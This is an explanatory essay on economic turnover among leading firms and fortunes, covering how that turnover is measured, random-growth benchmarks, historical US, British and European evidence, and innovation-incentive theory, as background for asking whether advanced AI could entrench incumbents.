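# Could advanced AI freeze turnover among dominant firms and fortunes?

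## What turnover at the top is and how it is measured

Turnover at the top occurs when new firms or people enter a top group of fixed size, such as an industry's four largest sellers or a country's 400 richest residents, and displace existing members. Scholars have long disagreed about how fast this happens. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, who popularised the phrase "creative destruction", held that newcomers with better products regularly unseat established leaders, while the business historian Alfred Chandler held that leading firms build up capabilities that keep them in front for a long time. Artificial intelligence has revived the debate because it may change what it costs to challenge a leader and how much of national income goes to owners of assets. The worry is entrenchment, a lasting fall in the chance that anyone displaces a leader.

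### AI models and "advanced AI"

The AI models discussed here are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which the model predicts a piece of text or attempts a task and a program adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. This cycle repeats on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Anyone who has the parameters and enough chips can then run the model, and each answer uses a little more computing power. The computing power used in both stages is usually called compute. Most of the expense of creating a model therefore comes before the first sale.

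A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability at the time. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anybody can download and run. Distillation is a shortcut in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It still described the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning a few sellers dominate it.

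"Advanced AI" ranges from current agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as writing and testing software, to systems that could do nearly all the work people now do. An argument that holds at one end of this range may fail at the other.

### Turnover and concentration

Concentration is the share of sales or wealth that the top group holds, whoever its members are. If an industry's four largest firms make 40% of its sales in one year and 60% twenty years later, the top four could be the same firms or entirely different ones. The same is true if their share stays constant.

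National statistics show the two quantities coming apart. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, in *The State of UK Competition Report April 2022*, found that the average share of each industry's five largest firms rose markedly after the 2008 financial crisis and then fell back part of the way. The leaders' hold on their places did not loosen to match. Before 2008 about five of an industry's ten largest firms had been in the top ten three years earlier, and since then the number has been between seven and eight. In the Netherlands concentration rose between 2011 and 2023 while the largest firms' ability to keep their rank stayed fairly stable on average, according to the Dutch competition authority's chief economist, de Bijl, in *No competition?*

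Turnover among fortunes can itself raise the concentration of wealth. In *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares*, Gomez (2023) splits the growth of a top group's share of wealth into three terms: the growth of the group's existing fortunes relative to the economy, the effect of people overtaking one another, and the effect of deaths and population growth. A newcomer enters by overtaking somebody at the group's lower edge, so each swap leaves the group richer than its old membership would have been. In an earlier version, *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* (2019), Gomez applied the method to the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, where under 10% of the 1983 households remained in 2017. From 1983 the top group's share of wealth grew by 3.9% a year. Existing fortunes growing faster than the economy contributed 1.9 percentage points, overtaking added 2.3, and deaths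 and population growth subtracted 0.3.

Gomez also compared two modelled economies. In the first, which resembles the United States before 1980, top fortunes grow no faster than total wealth, chance moves each of them by about 10% a year, and a household stays in the top group for about 25 years on average. In the second, top fortunes grow 2 percentage points a year faster than total wealth, and chance moves each of them by 27% a year. Wealth is more unequal in the second economy, but the average stay in the top group is shorter, at about 20 years. Rising concentration alone is therefore weak evidence of entrenchment.

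### Four measures

The survival share is the proportion of a top group's members still in it after a given number of years. If 12 of the 20 largest firms of 2010 are among the 20 largest in 2020, the survival share is 60%. The British figures above are survival shares, although the CMA labels them "rank persistence". For whole economies, *Why Do Big Firms Stay on Top?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) gives a survival share of 43.8% between 2000 and 2018 for the 20 largest firms in each country.

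The displacement hazard is the probability that a member of the top group drops out within a stated period. In *Declining Industrial Disruption*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021) use the chance that one of an industry's top four firms by sales is no longer a leader four years later. That chance has fallen since 2000. If 20 of 100 such firms are no longer leaders four years later, the four-year hazard is 20%, or about 5.4% a year if the risk is constant.

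Converting survival figures to yearly rates makes them look more comparable than they are. A survival share of 43.8% over 18 years implies a hazard of about 4.5% a year, while seven or eight survivors out of ten over three years implies 7% to 11%. The gap is partly real, because a country's largest firms are a different population from an industry's, but the length of the window also contributes. Firms near the bottom of a list drop off and return, so many exits counted over a short window don't show up over a long one. Hazards can be compared safely only when the group size and window length match.

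Rank persistence is how closely the order of the leaders in one year matches their order some years later. It is often measured with a rank correlation, which equals 1 when the order is unchanged and −1 when it is fully reversed. If only the top two of five firms trade places, the correlation is 0.9, while the survival share is still 100%.

The OECD's *Competition and market dynamism* defines market share instability as how much the leading firms' shares of sales vary from one year to the next. If the leader falls from 40% to 36% of the market while the runner-up rises from 25% to 30%, the absolute changes add up to 9 percentage points of instability, even though the ranking is the same. The measure can therefore detect pressure on a leader before it is displaced. Across 15 European countries, the OECD found that instability fell between 2000 and 2019, while the average share of the top four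 firms rose from 26% to 32%. A 2025 OECD working paper, *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders*, also covers 15 countries over those years but combines several measures. It found that leaders' exposure to challenge was fairly stable overall, with some signs of decline. Claims of entrenchment based on a single indicator therefore call for some caution.

### Random growth as a baseline

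Judging whether turnover is slow requires a benchmark. Sutton (2004) points out in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate* that if the typical market leader lasts 20 years, Chandler's followers can call that long and Schumpeter's short. As a neutral benchmark, Sutton proposed that the gap between the leader and its rival follows a random walk, with no tendency to widen or close. Leads in such processes last far longer than intuition suggests, for reasons that are "more a matter of arithmetic than economics".

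The random growth model applies this idea to the size of firms and fortunes. Growth rates depend heavily on chance, and in the simplest version, known as Gibrat's law, they follow the same distribution at every size. Growth compounds, so it is convenient to work with the natural logarithm of size, in which successive years of growth add up.

Let the leader's log size exceed a rival's by d. Let each firm's yearly log growth have standard deviation s, independently of the other's, and let the leader grow faster by m a year on average. After T years the expected gap is d + mT. Each firm's luck adds s²T to the variance of the gap, so the gap's standard deviation is s√(2T). The rival is ahead if the gap has fallen below zero, and the probability of that is

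Φ( −(d + mT) / (s√(2T)) )

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value.

Suppose a leader is twice the size of its rival, so that d = 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Neither firm has an advantage in growth, and the horizon is ten years. We set s to 0.2, which means that a firm's growth typically differs from its average by about 20 percentage points a year. The denominator is 0.2 × √20, or 0.894, and the ratio is −0.775. Φ then gives the smaller firm about a 22% chance of being the larger of the two after a decade, through luck alone. The table changes one input at a time.

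| Case | Leader's size relative to rival | s | m | Chance the rival is ahead after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 times | 0.2 | 0 | 22% |
| Wider gap | 4 times | 0.2 | 0 | 6% |
| Less dispersion | 2 times | 0.1 | 0 | 6% |
| Faster growth for the leader | 2 times | 0.2 | 0.05 | 9% |

These are the chances that the rival is ahead in year ten. When m is zero, the chance that it has been ahead at some point by then is twice as high, about 44% in the baseline, because a rival that draws level is as likely to fall back afterwards as to pull away.

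Sutton tested this "ever overtaken" version on yearly market shares in 45 Japanese manufacturing industries between 1974 and 1999. Japan suited the test because mergers, which can remove a firm from the rankings without a rival overtaking it, were rare there. Over one 15-year period, the second-placed firm overtook the leader in 11 industries. The random walk predicted 14.7, with a 95% range of 9.4 to 18.9, so the shortfall could be due to chance. When Sutton repeated the count from several starting dates, it fell outside the range in two cases out of four. In the version published in 2007, Sutton concluded only that leadership lasts longer than the random walk predicts in at least some industries. Leaders in these data lasted somewhat longer than chance implies, but chance accounts for most of their persistence.

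Some of the model's assumptions fit the data well. Sutton found almost no correlation between the yearly share changes of the top two firms, except in four highly concentrated industries. Gomez found that one year's growth in a Forbes 400 fortune barely predicted the next year's. The assumption of equal dispersion is harder to defend. In the Japanese data, a firm with four times the market share of another had proportional swings about half as large. Giving the leader in the worked example correspondingly smaller swings lowers the rival's chance from 22% to about 19%.

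A more awkward problem is that the largest firms are too young. If luck at ordinary growth rates were the only way up, they would have needed centuries to reach their size. *The Dynamics of Inequality* (Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues, 2016) quotes the economist Erzo Luttmer: "Gibrat implies 750-year-old firms." The paper, which is about the rapid rise of top incomes, adds two departures from Gibrat's law. Some individuals or firms are high-growth types for a while, and growth can depend on size. The first departure speeds up the arrival of newcomers, so a baseline without it understates how quickly a small challenger can become a threat.

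Survival at the top also depends less on rank than a pure random-growth model predicts. In that model, the largest firm on a list is much safer than one near the lower edge, because it would have to shrink more to drop off. *Schumpeterian Dynamism or Socialization* (Van Esbroeck 2025) examines large firms in Europe, North America and Asia, along with almost two centuries of the Brussels Stock Exchange. It finds that firms have a similar chance of staying at the top whatever their rank, and that those there longest are only slightly more likely to stay. This pattern suggests a roughly constant yearly risk of falling out, which Van Esbroeck combines with random growth. If this is right, size protects a leader less than the table implies.

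### Four routes to entrenchment

Entrenchment can result from a wider gap, less dispersion, faster growth for the large, or fewer entrants. With a wider gap, a challenger needs a longer run of luck, so raising the leader's size from twice to four times the rival's cuts the ten-year risk from 22% to 6%. Halving s in the example has the same effect, because rivals rarely have the exceptional years they would need. If the leader instead grows five points a year faster, the ten-year risk falls only to 9%, but this advantage accumulates and over longer horizons has a larger effect than the other terms.

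The leader's chance of being overtaken also depends heavily on the number of challengers, which a formula for two firms leaves out. The chance that at least one rival is ahead after ten years is 22% with one rival half the leader's size, about 34% with two such rivals, and about 52% with five. These figures allow for the fact that a bad decade for the leader helps every rival at once. Preventing new firms from forming, or acquiring them while they are small, therefore lowers the leader's hazard of being overtaken, even if each remaining rival is as likely to overtake it as before.

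The routes interact. High dispersion reshuffles the ranking, but over decades it also widens the gap between the largest and the rest. In Gomez's calculations, the reshuffling effect is stronger for realistic values. Several changes in the leader's favour compound sharply. A fourfold gap, s of 0.1 and a five-point growth advantage together cut the ten-year risk to roughly one in 80,000. That number is not a literal estimate, because yearly changes in the Forbes fortunes include many more extreme values than a normal curve allows, and such rare shocks would topple a leader who looked safe.

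Freezing turnover here means pushing the displacement hazard far below its historical range and keeping it there, though not necessarily at zero. At 4.5% a year, half of a top group's original members are gone in about 15 years; at 0.5% a year, this takes nearly 140. A short period without exits is weak evidence of a freeze. If 20 firms each face an independent 4.5% yearly hazard, there is about a 16% chance that none will exit in two years and about a 1% chance that none will exit in five.

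## Turnover among the largest firms since 1900

Over half a century or more, most of the largest American firms have lost their places. In *Superstar Firms Through the Generations*, Ma, Pugsley and colleagues (2025) tracked the country's biggest industrial firms, meaning manufacturers and mining companies, across lists from 1917, 1955 and 2018. *Fortune* magazine's 2018 list of the 1,000 largest American companies includes 388 industrial firms. Of the 388 industrial firms with the highest sales in 1955, only 21% were on the 2018 list.

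Takeovers explain many of the absences. Companies on the 2018 list had bought another 21% of the 1955 group, and foreign companies, which the list leaves out, had bought 22%. The remaining 36% left the list in some other way.

The estimated rate of displacement depends heavily on how takeovers are counted. If the yearly risk is constant, 21% survival over 63 years implies a risk of about 2.4% a year, at which half of a group would be displaced in 28 years. Counting a firm as a survivor when its buyer is on the 2018 list lowers the risk to 1.4%, and counting foreign takeovers as survival too lowers it to 0.7%. Ma and colleagues warn that these broader counts may overstate persistence, because some firms sold themselves out of weakness. Dow Chemical bought Union Carbide after accidents and poor performance, and U.S. Steel bought National Steel out of bankruptcy. But the strict count treats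 Quaker Oats as displaced because PepsiCo bought it, though no rival had overtaken it in any ordinary sense.

### A generation that outlasted its members

The founding years of firms on all three lists cluster between 1880 and 1920. Firms from those decades made up 55% of the 1955 group and still 35% of the 2018 group. As a result, the largest firms have aged. The median large industrial firm was 30 years old in 1917, 57 in 1955 and 98 in 2018. The median rose by 41 years between 1955 and 2018, compared with the 63 it would have risen if the same firms had stayed on top.

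Firms founded between 1880 and 1920 kept their place among the largest much better as a group than individually, so ages like these can make corporate giants seem harder to displace than they are. Of the 388 leading industrial firms in 2018, 137 dated from that period, but only 50 of those had been in the top 388 in 1955. The other 87, including Clorox, Harley-Davidson, Nucor and Xerox, were old firms that reached the top group after 1955. Firms founded in the 1910s made up 37 of the leaders in 1955 and 38 in 2018, yet only nine of the 37 were still on the list in 2018.

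Early leaders from the favoured generation were not much more likely to survive than other firms. The 55% share in 1955 amounts to about 213 firms. If 50 of them remained in 2018, their survival rate was about 23%, compared with 21% for the whole group.

Ma and colleagues dated each firm from the start of its operations, using company documents where they could. They kept the acquirer's starting year after an acquisition and used the older partner's after a merger of equals, which makes some firms look older than their present form. The pattern barely changes when they drop firms with complicated histories.

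Germany's largest industrial firms show the same ageing generation from around 1900, but Britain's do not. Ma and colleagues infer that American regulation cannot be the whole cause, because Germany had different rules. They also infer that wartime production is an unlikely cause, because Britain had it too. The British comparison is rougher than the others because its lists rank firms by stock-market value in 1919 and 1948 but by sales in 2018.

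No single generation of firms has stayed dominant in American retail and wholesale either. Most of the leaders in the 1950s were founded in the decades around 1900, while most of those in 2018 were founded from the 1960s to the 1980s. The median age of the top 50 rose only from 62 years in 1956 to 75 in 2018. Nine of the top 50 firms of the mid-1950s were still in the top 50 in 2018. Other members of the 2018 group had bought 14 more, including eight bought by Macy's.

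That gives retail a survival share of 18%, close to the 21% for industrial firms, although the groups differ in size. Leading firms were about as likely to be replaced in both sectors, but in industry the replacement was often a firm of the same age, while in retail it was usually a younger one.

Few service companies were large enough to rank among the country's biggest before the 1970s. The 139 on the 2018 list had a median age of only 43, up from 31 among the largest in 1995. Ma and colleagues think that service firms founded around the time of the computing revolution could become another long-lived generation, but that it will take several more decades to tell.

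### How a new technology can create a lasting generation

To explain the industrial pattern, Ma and colleagues extend a standard model of firms by the economist Hugo Hopenhayn. New firms pay a cost to enter, discover how productive they are, and then experience good and bad luck every year. They close when expected profits no longer justify their overheads. The logarithm of a firm's productivity z at age a is

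log z = log e + ζa + ρᵃ log s₀ + (luck since entry)

where e is a permanent advantage, ζ is the rate at which the firm learns from experience, s₀ is its luck at birth, and ρ is the fraction of past luck that carries over from one year to the next. Ma and colleagues choose values that reproduce the growth, exit and age of real firms as closely as possible. The carry-over is 0.915, so the effect of a lucky year halves in about eight years. In the random walk described earlier, luck never fades. Here a firm needs a large permanent advantage as well as luck to reach the top.

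The new technology is the large-scale, capital-intensive production of the Second Industrial Revolution, dated in the model from 1860 to 1900. A traditional firm with n workers and productivity z produces z × n^0.64. A modern firm also uses capital k and produces z × k^0.144 × n^0.64. Because the modern firm's exponents add up to more, its returns diminish more slowly as it expands, so doubling productivity makes it about 25 times as large, compared with about 7 times for a traditional firm.

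Adopting the technology costs the equivalent of 27,000 units of labour in 1860 and 8,000 by 1899, while the median firm uses about nine. Only exceptionally productive entrants, roughly one in a thousand, find it worth adopting. The model also assumes that existing firms cannot switch because their organisation is too hard to change, which gives newcomers that adopt the technology an edge over every older firm.

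Firms enter in large numbers while the adoption cost is falling. Once it stops falling, entry drops and stays low. Learning raises early adopters' productivity by only 0.3% a year, but a 60-year head start makes a firm about 20% more productive than a later entrant, which at modern scale makes it about 2.3 times as large. Luck keeps replacing individual leaders throughout, but many of the replacements come from the same generation and already had the right technology but had been less lucky.

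Both the speed of adoption and learning matter. When Ma and colleagues stretch the fall in adoption cost over more than a century, no cluster forms around 1900. This might explain Britain, where Chandler thought firms were slow to adopt modern production and management. When they remove learning, the early generation is still visible in 2018 but no longer the most common. For retail and wholesale, the best-fitting learning rate is practically zero. Raising it to 0.4% a year would increase the median age of the leaders from 59 to 87.

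Ma and colleagues also test two rival explanations against the same facts. The first is that fast market growth until 1970 attracted unusually many entrants, and the second is that entry became steadily more expensive. Both versions include learning but leave out the new technology.

| Top industrial firms | Actual | New technology | Market growth | Entry costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median age in 2018 | 98 | 100 | 96 | 101 |
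| Share born 1880–1919, in 1955 | 55% | 56% | 41% | 47% |
| Share born 1880–1919, in 2018 | 35% | 38% | 27% | 31% |
| Overlap between 1955 and 2018 leaders | 21% | Similar | Moderate | Almost none |

All three versions produce leaders about a century old, so the age of today's giants is weak evidence about why they are old. The market-growth version fails because it favours the wrong generation. Its most common leaders in 2018 date from the 1960s, the end of the boom, because firms from that decade benefited from fast growth and have had the least time to fail.

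Rising entry costs protect every existing firm, including firms from the early 1800s that had largely been displaced by 1955. To displace them, the entry-cost version requires much larger yearly shocks than the technology version, with a standard deviation of 0.45 rather than 0.175. Shocks that large also displace nearly all the leaders of 1955 before 2018. This is evidence against entry costs as the origin of the 1900 generation, but higher entry costs may still have helped protect leaders in recent decades.

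The preferred model has weaknesses too. It underestimates the exit rate of firms aged 11 to 15, at 3.0% against 5.3% in the data. It also lets firms change size at no cost, so an ordinary yearly shock would more than double a modern giant's workforce or cut it by more than half. Real giants seldom change that fast. The model is therefore more reliable for predicting which generation of firms leads than for estimating the yearly risk facing any one leader.

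If AI resembled the industrial technology in this model, it would first bring in new leading firms. Their generation might then dominate for a very long time. In the model, the industrial generation is still visible 250 years after the technology arrives, although the individual firms in it keep changing. But this depends on incumbents being unable to adopt the technology. If they can adopt AI as readily as newcomers, the newcomers lose the advantage that let them overtake older firms.

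### Industry leaders since the 1970s

Bessen and colleagues measure the chance that one of an industry's top four firms will be displaced within four years. That chance rose until around 2000, then fell steeply. A comparison of 1955 with 2018 cannot show this reversal.

The chance that a leading firm loses its place within four years fell from over 20% to around 10%, according to an essay by Bessen quoted in *innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech* (Becker's Hospital Review). The yearly chance fell from about 5.4% to 2.6%, which lengthens the time it takes for half of a set of leaders to lose their places from 12 years to 26. *Unlocking Frontier Technology* (Bessen, 2021) similarly puts the chance at half its late-1990s level, and a 2022 book by Bessen, quoted in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), puts it at less than half. The fall was smaller in some industries,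 such as banking, where the four-year rate went from 14.9% in the 1990s to 10.1% in the 2010s (Bessen, 2023, *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation*).

Starting in the late 1990s makes the decline in turnover look larger, because turnover was then at a peak. Michel, who summarised the research for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, notes that turnover among the 100 largest firms followed the same path and returned to lows last seen in the 1970s. Leading firms are much less likely to lose their position than they were in 2000, but perhaps not much less likely than in 1975.

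Bessen and colleagues attribute the fall in turnover mainly to software that leading firms develop for their own use. American companies outside the software business now spend more than $240 billion a year on such systems, up from $19 billion in 1985, and the top four firms in each industry have increased their spending eightfold since 2000. Walmart's systems manage more than 100,000 items per store and adjust stock quickly as demand changes. A small retailer with a better idea but no comparable system grows more slowly than it once would have. Across the economy, firms at a given level of productivity grew only half as fast after 2000 as in the 1980s and 1990s, so productive challengers take longer to threaten the leading firms.

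Part of the case for software comes from ruling out other explanations. If acquisitions, lobbying, research spending or scale economies had caused the change, the gap between leaders and second-tier firms on those measures should have widened around the same time, but it did not. The top four's rate of acquisitions, for example, peaked in the mid-1990s and has since stayed near 0.6 a year. The gap in intangibles did widen, especially in software, and displacement declined only in industries where leaders had invested in their own information technology. Leaders with higher markups, meaning prices further above cost, were more likely to lose their places.

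Bessen and colleagues conclude that the relationship appears to be causal. That is plausible, but the causation could also run the other way, because leading firms that already feel secure may be more willing to pay for large systems that take years to build. Other things also changed around 2000. A column in Business Standard raises the possibility that deregulation of several major industries from the 1970s to the 1990s increased competition, which then eased once deregulation ended. The column also reports that the volatility of profits and sales mostly levelled off after 2000 rather than falling. If so, smaller differences in firms' growth rates are unlikely to explain much of the drop in turnover.

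Walmart's software systems helped it overtake Sears and Kmart in the 1990s, so they raised turnover before they began to suppress it. This complicates any general rule about how technology affects turnover.

### Studies that find a different trend

In *The Changing Structure of Corporate Profits*, Frank and Gao (2025) dispute that leading firms have become more entrenched. They study publicly traded American firms from 1971 to 2022, excluding financial firms, utilities, railways and telecommunications companies. About 30% of firms in the top fifth exit within five years, and this figure is much the same in early and recent decades. The rates at which firms move between size classes have also been stable.

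Large firms did cut their running costs more than the median firm and gain more from falling interest rates, and the top fifth became larger and more profitable relative to the median. But firms still found it harder to keep exceptional profits than to stay large.

These findings conflict with those of Bessen and colleagues less than they seem to. Frank and Gao estimate exits separately from moves between size classes, so an exit appears to mean that a firm left the stock market through failure, a takeover or a return to private ownership. A leader's chance of being taken over can stay constant while its chance of slipping from third to fifth in its industry falls. Stable rates of movement between size classes are also a weak test of whether leaders keep their industry rank, because the top fifth contains hundreds of companies. A firm could drop from second to tenth in its industry and still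 be in the top fifth.

Entry, however, fell sharply after 2000 in Frank and Gao's data. They link this to easier funding for private firms and to the higher cost of going public after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that tightened accounting rules. A challenger that stays private cannot displace anyone in a ranking of listed companies, however fast it grows, so such rankings make the leaders look safer than they are. Bessen's 2022 book draws partly on Compustat, a database of listed companies' accounts, and partly on NETS, which also covers private businesses. Including NETS reduces the problem, though it is unclear by how much.

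European evidence suggests that leading firms have become somewhat more secure, though the findings are mixed. Of the two OECD studies described earlier, one found steadier market shares and the other found little overall change in leaders' exposure to challenge. Leading British firms did become more secure, but the shift came with the 2008 financial crisis, not around 2000, so scarce credit for challengers is at least as plausible an explanation as software. Leading Dutch firms were no better at holding their rank in 2023 than in 2011.

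Sutton's Japanese leaders lasted only a little longer than chance would predict, which suggests that long leadership was common well before the recent surge in software. Van Esbroeck's Brussels data cover almost two centuries and suggest that the yearly risk of dropping out was fairly constant. Neither study shows whether leaders have become safer since 2000, but both weaken the case that long leadership is a modern abnormality.

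### Why the results differ

Converting the main findings to yearly hazards shows how widely they vary. The conversion assumes a constant risk throughout each window.

| Group | Window | Share that left | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 388 largest US industrial firms of 1955 | 63 years | 79% | 2.4% |
| The same, with firms bought by 2018 list members counted as survivors | 63 years | 58% | 1.4% |
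| 50 largest US retailers and wholesalers of the mid-1950s | About 63 years | 82% | 2.7% |
| Top four in each US industry, late 1990s | 4 years | Just over 20% | About 5.4% |
| Top four in each US industry, about 20 years later | 4 years | About 10% | 2.6% |
| Top fifth of listed US firms, 1971–2022 | 5 years | About 30% | 6.9% |
| Top ten in each British industry, before 2008 | 3 years | About 50% | 21% |
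| Top ten in each British industry, since 2008 | 3 years | 20–30% | 7–11% |
| 20 largest firms in each country in 2000 | 18 years | 56% | 4.5% |

Much of this spread comes from the definitions. In a small industry, the tenth-largest firm may be only slightly bigger than the eleventh, and a single large order can reverse their ranks. A national list ranks companies from different industries together, so a steelmaker can lose its place to a software company when demand shifts, even if it still outsells every other steelmaker. Industry lists don't show that kind of replacement, which matters for who holds economic power.

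Measured turnover also depends on how size is defined. Market value reflects what investors expect, so a ranking based on it can change before any firm's sales do. Ma and colleagues preferred sales partly for that reason, and partly because rankings by market value leave out private firms, which included Ford until the 1950s. The number of listed American firms halved between the 1990s and the 2010s, so a stock-market list from 2015 covers a narrower part of the economy than one from 1995.

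Mergers can raise or lower measured turnover. A takeover raises it by removing the acquired leader and opening a place for another firm. But if the buyer is also a leader, the merged firm is larger and harder to overtake. Mergers were too rare in Sutton's Japanese data to matter much, but they affected nearly half of the 1955 American industrial leaders, so no single survival figure is definitive.

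Large American firms have gained ground as a group while individual large firms kept losing their places, so rising concentration does not by itself show that turnover has slowed. Frank and Gao cite research documenting the growing importance of the top 1% of American firms over the past century, and by 2018 the sales of the thousand largest exceeded 40% of the private sector's gross output. Concentration rose most strongly before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and afterwards in services, retail and wholesale. Retail became more concentrated in the same decades that younger chains were replacing most of its old leaders.

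The best-supported claim about recent change is that leaders of individual American industries have become harder to displace since about 2000, probably by about half, and that British leaders have too since 2008. The evidence that large firms in general have become more persistent is much weaker, and the evidence that software caused the American change is suggestive but incomplete.

The lowest hazard in the table is 1.4% a year, a rate at which half of a group is gone in 50 years. The figure falls to 0.7%, close to the 0.5% that would amount to a freeze, only if every acquired industrial firm is counted as a survivor. Most of these records stop by 2023, before AI models were in wide commercial use, so they provide a baseline for judging AI's effects but don't measure those effects.

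## Why leading firms keep or lose their position

Luck accounts for much of the turnover among leading firms, but a leader's chance of keeping its position also depends on who invests in new products and cheaper production. Economists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether an incumbent or a challenger has the stronger reason to invest. A single numerical example shows why their best-known results conflict.

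### Who gains more from an innovation

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than a challenger that would take the whole market, because the monopolist's new profit replaces profit it already earns. Economists now call this the replacement effect. For example, if a monopolist earns 100 and a new production process would raise the profit from controlling the market to 120, the monopolist gains only 20 from the process, while the challenger gains 120.

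Arrow assumed that nobody else could invent the process, so the monopolist risked nothing by waiting. Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that a challenger takes the whole market only if the innovation is "drastic", meaning that the most profitable price under the new process is below the cost of the old one. If the old process costs 10 a unit and the owner of the new one would charge 8, the old producer has to stop producing. After a smaller improvement, competition from the old process limits what the challenger can earn. Arrow showed that the monopolist still has less to gain than the challenger in that case, provided the challenger would have earned nothing from the old process.

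In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist that does face a threat. Suppose the monopolist earns a profit of 100, and a challenger needs a patent to enter the market. If it enters, each firm will earn 40. The challenger will therefore pay up to 40 for the patent, while the monopolist will pay up to 60 to prevent its profit from falling to 40. The monopolist can bid 20 more because competition would reduce the total profit from 100 to 80. It may therefore buy a patent it does not intend to use.

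Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that this result depends on a hidden assumption that inventors cannot sell their patents. If they can, a challenger that is better at research always wins the patent race, but the incumbent can still keep its monopoly by buying the patent. In the example, the patent is worth 40 to the challenger and 60 to the monopolist, so both gain from a sale at 50, and the monopoly survives unless competition law prevents the deal.

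In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the highest bidder is sure to get the patent, as in an auction. Jennifer Reinganum instead assumed that nobody knows in advance when research will succeed, which is also true in practice. An incumbent that spends more on research hastens the end of its existing profits, while a challenger has no such profits to lose. In her model, when the innovation is drastic, the incumbent therefore invests less than the challenger and is more likely to lose.

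A simplified calculation connects the three results. Let p be the chance that the challenger succeeds if the monopolist does nothing, and suppose the monopolist can pre-empt the challenger by innovating. If the whole market is at stake, the monopolist gains 120 − (1 − p) × 100, or 20 + 100p, by innovating. If entry would split the market and the innovation is otherwise useless to the monopolist, it gains 60p.

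| Chance of entry if the monopolist does nothing | Whole market at stake: monopolist's gain | Whole market at stake: challenger's gain | Market would split: monopolist's gain | Market would split: challenger's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 120 | 0 | 40 |
| 30% | 50 | 120 | 18 | 40 |
| 67% | 87 | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| 100% | 120 | 120 | 60 | 40 |

In this example, the monopolist has more to gain than the challenger only if entry is more than two-thirds likely and would leave the monopolist in business. The monopolist never has the stronger motive when the innovation is drastic. An incumbent that underestimates a threat will also invest too little to stop it.

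The replacement effect is less general for new products than for new processes. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, find that a monopolist can gain more than a challenger from a product that appeals to different tastes, because the challenger would have to compete with the old product. If the new product is simply better than the old one, the monopolist's incentive cannot be greater than the challenger's. The empirical studies that Gilbert surveyed gave moderate support to the idea that large firms profit more from cheaper processes, which they can apply to more output, but little evidence that monopoly encourages new products.

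Hard disk drives offer a rare chance to measure these motives in one industry. Desktop computers used 5.25-inch drives in the 1980s and mostly 3.5-inch drives in the 1990s. Incumbents were slower than entrants to adopt the smaller size, and firms that made only the older size had disappeared by about 2000. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) uses data for 1981 to 1998 to estimate how far the two sizes competed for the same buyers, what they cost to produce, and what each type of firm had to spend to switch. It then simulates the industry with firms ignoring one motive at a time.

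The incumbents' reluctance to take sales from their own older drives explained at least 51% of their delay. They were late even though they had strong reasons to pre-empt rivals and could innovate more cheaply than entrants. Igami assumes that firms forecast the industry's future rationally, which may overstate their foresight. But the model shows that an incumbent can lose its position without making a mistake, because protecting today's profits may be worth more to it than leading the next generation.

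### Fixed costs that deter entry

A challenger with a better product can still fail if the incumbent produces much more cheaply. *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy* (De Ridder, 2019) models this using intangibles, productive assets without physical form, such as software. A retailer that develops a stock-control system has to pay for it however much it sells, but using the system for one more sale costs almost nothing. The system raises the firm's fixed costs and lowers its marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit.

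In the model, a firm can reduce its marginal cost to a fraction s of the original level by paying a fixed cost of

wφ(s⁻² − 1)

where w is the wage and φ is higher for firms that are worse at using intangibles. Cutting marginal cost by 20% requires 0.56wφ, while halving it requires 3wφ, more than five times as much. Firms draw different values of φ when they start and keep them, so some can always cut their costs further than others.

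In De Ridder's model, challengers try to win a product market by inventing a better version of the product, but an efficient incumbent can respond by cutting its price. The challenger succeeds only if its quality advantage outweighs the price difference, whereas in the standard model that De Ridder extends, the better version always wins. If the incumbent's break-even price is 10% below the challenger's, the challenger's version has to be at least 11% better. In the American version of the model, the average improvement is 6%, and only about 16% of improvements would be large enough. Firms that expect to fail do less research, and fewer new firms enter.

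De Ridder infers fixed costs from accounting data. If a firm keeps 20% of its revenue after paying marginal costs but reports a profit of only 5%, the other 15% of revenue must have gone to fixed costs. By this measure, fixed costs rose from 13% to 23% of total costs among listed American firms between 1979 and 2015. In France, where the data cover nearly all firms outside finance and agriculture, they rose from about 9% to 14% between 1994 and 2016. Firms that spend more on software tend to have higher fixed costs, as the model requires.

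To simulate the rise of intangibles, De Ridder adds a small group of more efficient entrants. In the American version of his model, 7.9% of new firms can achieve a given cost reduction for 26% less than others. In the French version, 4.4% can do so for 17% less. These firms are disruptive at first, and American productivity growth speeds up for eight years. As they take over more markets, later entrants increasingly have to compete with them, and both entry and growth decline.

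| Change, in percentage points | US model | US data | French model | French data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs as a share of total costs | +10.6 | +10.6 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| Rate of firm entry | −4.6 | −5.8 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| Average markup | +14.6 | +27 | +5.6 | +11 |
| Yearly productivity growth | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.3 |

De Ridder chose the number of efficient firms and the size of their advantage to match the changes in fixed costs and entry as closely as possible, so the first two rows are not independent tests. In the other two rows, the model accounts for about half of the rise in markups in each country and a third of the American growth slowdown, but very little of the French slowdown. Intangibles seem to explain a substantial part of the changes in the United States and a smaller part in France.

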